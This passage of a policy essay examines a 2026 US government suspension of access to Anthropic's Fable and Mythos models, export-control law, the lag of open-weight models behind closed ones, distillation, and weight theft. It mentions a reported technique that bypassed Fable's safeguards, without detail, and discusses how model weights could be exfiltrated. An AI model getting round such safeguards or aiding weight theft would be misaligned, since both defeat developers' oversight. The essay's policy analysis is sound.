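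Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that holding every company to this standard would essentially halt new releases. The company later reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, could find the same flaws.

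Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but others can check this claim by running the weaker models, while the government published no technical evidence. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's claim that this weakness gave attackers nothing new. It is less reassuring about future weaknesses, because Anthropic itself thinks somebody will probably find a method that defeats all of a model's safeguards, though nobody had yet done so with Fable.

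On 26 June Commerce made an exception that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of partners at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed off, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This order makes sense if one trusts a short list of known users more than safeguards against unknown ones.

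Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then the company had trained an improved filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

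### Is answering a question an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it immediately needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. No earlier letter had covered all foreigners.

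The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for this concern. But a risk from those countries doesn't readily explain why Canadian civilians should be excluded too.

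It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein thinks this rule fits weights well, since they are the technology itself. But Fable's users never received the weights, and the Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

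The Commerce Department could have argued that giving someone access to a model amounts to handing over the model, because a user can extract its abilities by asking it enough questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. A skilled programmer can, with much work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

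An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The order was no longer in effect a week later.

### Are intangible goods harder to control?

Many critics thought Commerce had chosen the wrong tool. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) points out that export controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. The best-known failure is encryption, which the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the code of one encryption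 method on T-shirts. Court rulings and government decisions eventually undid the restrictions.

This precedent applies strongly to training methods, because a good idea about training could also be short enough to print on a T-shirt. It is weaker for weights, which are far too large to print and which few organisations can produce. It hardly applies to access. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* suggests that access to a model in the cloud may be even harder to regulate than software, but Anthropic had shut off users worldwide within hours. Regulators will find it hard to block only the people they mean to block. A company could block people more selectively by checking identities before giving access, though a determined user can borrow somebody else's account.

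The shutdown also hurt people the government wanted to help. More than 100 security researchers objected that it was hampering their defensive work. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm*, from a think tank on transatlantic relations, called the ban irrelevant to the real problem of exploitable flaws throughout much commercial software. It also warned that foreign customers now had reason to doubt American suppliers. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, from an association of privacy professionals, is more sympathetic to the government. It argues that officials were trying to deal with a safety problem, and that the order applied to foreigners only because export control was the one legal tool available.

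The order worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights private. The Commerce Department could do nothing about the copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot undo the release. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, hosting sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but other copies remain. The developer also cannot make anyone install a fix. Anthropic, by contrast, could put its new filter in front of every Fable user at once.

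The lag between the best closed models and comparable open ones has shrunk. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lag was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch later put it at six months to a year, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

The most careful test of hacking ability comes from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. It gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. Across all its comparisons, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most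 of 2025.

Other tests show an even smaller gap. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared models on a defensive task, turning reports about hackers into rules for detecting them. The best open and closed models scored within 0.04 of each other, out of 1, on every measure. But several scored above 0.9, and a test can't show how far apart the top models are when their scores are nearly perfect. The typical closed model still outscored the typical open one on most measures.

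In August 2025 OpenAI found that an open-weight model it was about to publish scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a written test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Such a test covers only the laboratory skill that can be put into questions, so the result is better evidence of the gap between the models than of what a beginner could do with either.

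These lags are measured from one public release to another. Companies keep stronger models to themselves for a time, so the best open model is further behind the best existing model than these lags suggest. If a company never released a model, its competitors also couldn't learn from the model's answers, which might slow them further.

Even so, a small group that would need more than four years to train its own model waits only five months if a well-equipped company publishes a comparable one by then. Chip controls can therefore keep an ability from small groups only if nobody with enough chips publishes the weights of a model that has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Chinese developers, whom Washington does not control, have become particularly important publishers of open-weight models.

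### Distillation and theft

A company can acquire some of a rival's abilities without obtaining its model's weights. In **distillation**, it sends the rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has frequently accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to Claude. Such accusations are hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic can see who is asking but not what they do with the answers, and a rival can reply that its model learned from AI-written text on the web.

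Distillation is slower and less complete than theft. The copying company needs a decent model of its own and the chips to train it, and that model gains mainly the abilities the company's questions cover. The owner can look for accounts that send suspiciously systematic questions, but large customers also send millions of requests. Releasing a model only to vetted partners, as with Mythos 5, protects it much better but gives up most of the revenue.

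A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model. The owner still has the original, so an inventory that might reveal missing plutonium would not reveal the theft. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. A company that never hands out its weights can protect them more easily, because stealing them requires an unusually large transfer that guards can look for. A million answers of 2,000 characters each come to about two gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of a 2.4-terabyte model. If a data centre normally sends out only text, its owner can limit outgoing traffic to, for example, ten megabits per second, at which copying the weights would take 22 days.

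Such limits do not stop an employee who can plug in a hard drive. The physical protection methods used for nuclear material apply almost unchanged to this threat: few people have access, two must be present for anything sensitive, and guards search people at the door. But guards who catch a thief at the fence of a nuclear store can recover the plutonium. A company has to stop the first copy of a file from leaving, because afterwards it can only hope that the thief does not share it.

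### What companies keep secret

AI companies used to publish many of their training methods. The leading ones now keep much of this knowledge secret, even from outsiders they invite to check on safety.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic let METR see internal evidence but could remove anything non-public from the published version. It removed most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid publishing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

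METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had cut the evidence behind them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what was cut.

Here a company is controlling knowledge without a statute, and no one can appeal its decisions to a court. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival would copy a method that doubles the speed of research. But the same cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR's involvement makes the secrecy easier to accept, because at least one outside group saw the evidence. However, METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have helped to choose between them, and governments deciding whether AI research is speeding up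 dangerously would want to see the material that Anthropic removed.

Training methods also spread when researchers change jobs. In 2021, a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, a competitor, and California law does not let employers enforce most agreements that would prevent such moves. A researcher may leave every document behind and still remember which experiments failed. Much of this skill is tacit, as it was for the bomb designers, so it spreads slowly from person to person.

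A government that tried to hold on to AI researchers would soon harm its own companies. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models. Rozenshtein warned that even a narrower control on weights might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. In the long run, such restrictions would also make foreign researchers harder to recruit.

Skill may not always spread slowly, either. If models take over more of the research, their weights will contain some of the skill that used to be in researchers' heads, and anyone who obtains the weights will obtain that skill too.

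### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had needed no scarce material. In his imagined history, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

Szilard wants to keep this quiet, but few other physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Suppose he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Universities close their physics departments, and the dismissed physicists try to guess the reason. Some of them guess right and tell their friends. Even if nobody in America talks, scientists elsewhere make the same discovery.

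The government could try to control the materials instead. It could hardly eliminate metal, but it could ban glass and confiscate batteries. People would hide some, and broken glass would remain for years. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, states would turn to informers, constant police raids and summary executions. He calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the other one society breaks down altogether.

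Bostrom uses the story to introduce the hypothesis that, at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it greatly strengthens preventive policing or global government. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

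The story shows how much the control of nuclear weapons depends on a fact of physics. Governments could guard a few plants and stores, so they did not have to choose between surveillance and catastrophe. It is less clear that AI resembles Bostrom's easy bomb, which destroys a city at once and which nobody can defend against. A model that finds software flaws can also help people repair them, and a user who gets advice on a pathogen from a model must still do the laboratory work. The analogy would be close if a downloadable model let an untrained person kill on a vast scale with ordinary supplies.

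Bostrom also suggests a milder policy for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own machines. Most people already use closed AI models this way, by sending requests to a company that runs the model. The arrangement works as long as nobody publishes an equally capable model.

### Restriction or resilience

Some people want governments to restrict the strongest models. Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He wanted the government to have the power to block a model that failed, with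 protection against arbitrary or political decisions. The order he received had no such protection, which suggests that governments may use that power without it.

The case for restriction is that some harms are so large that governments should act before they have proof. If a government waits for proof that a model can help someone start a pandemic, a pandemic may happen first. A mistaken delay only loses time, but nobody can recall published weights after a mistaken release. Judge Warren made a similar argument in the *Progressive* case, and both arguments are incomplete without an estimate of how likely the harm is. Testing a model before release is one way to make that estimate.

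Kapoor and Narayanan think the harms of restricting AI models would outweigh the benefits. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, and AI has no equivalent. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, so a government serious about containment would have to restrict open models too, then approve each new release, and perhaps limit where researchers may travel. Bostrom, who is far more willing to consider such powers, expects controls to escalate in much the same way when there is no material to guard.

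They would rather make society harder to damage. Schools, hospitals and power grids could get help finding and fixing their software flaws, and suppliers could screen orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work whichever AI model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. Automated tools for finding software flaws are an encouraging precedent. They have worked faster than any human for years and anyone can download them, and defenders have made them part of ordinary security work.

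In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously AI's power to transform society but expect capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central. They also accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", so they disagree with those who favour restriction mainly about how much time to gain, what to give up for it, and how to use it.

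The case for relying on resilience has two weaknesses. First, Kapoor and Narayanan understate the role of chips, which help the leading companies keep the newest abilities to themselves until somebody publishes the weights. Second, resilience tends not to get built because everyone benefits from a sturdier system whether or not they helped pay for it, as Mengesha (2026) explains in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies' safety policies therefore concentrate on prevention and neglect joint plans for when it fails. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has done little so far to build resilience, and it is not obvious that it would do more if it gave up on restriction.

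### Does delay help defenders?

The value of a five-month delay depends on who can use the model during those months. Suppose defenders can use a new model at once, and attackers get an equivalent five months later. If a software company needs three months to find and repair the flaws that the model reveals, it finishes two months before the attackers get theirs. A hospital that needs 18 months to replace its old equipment will be exposed for 13 months instead of 18. The delay helps both if they start work right away. If the hospital waits for the first attack, the delay only postpones that attack.

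By this standard, the June order achieved very little in its first two weeks, because defenders lost access to the models along with everyone else. The exception of 26 June was more useful because it gave organisations that run important systems a tool the public did not have.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) warns against treating the lag between releases as time gained. Anyone who claims a restriction gains time should name the people it will delay, list what they could use instead, and state what protection will be in place by when. A government with its own AI laboratory may not be delayed at all. A criminal who depends on downloads is delayed by roughly the full lag, and so is a small clinic that isn't on the list of trusted partners.

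The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found will test this, because both companies expect to finish replacing their own encryption by the middle of 2027. If open-weight models reach the same ability four to seven months after the December announcement, anyone could use a downloaded model to look for the weaknesses by some point between April and July 2027. That is about when the two companies would finish, and slower organisations would be late. The lag may well be longer, because the models that found the weaknesses were unreleased and AISI measured the lag on much more routine tasks. Even so, a bank that has not begun to replace its encryption would be unwise to count on a longer lag.
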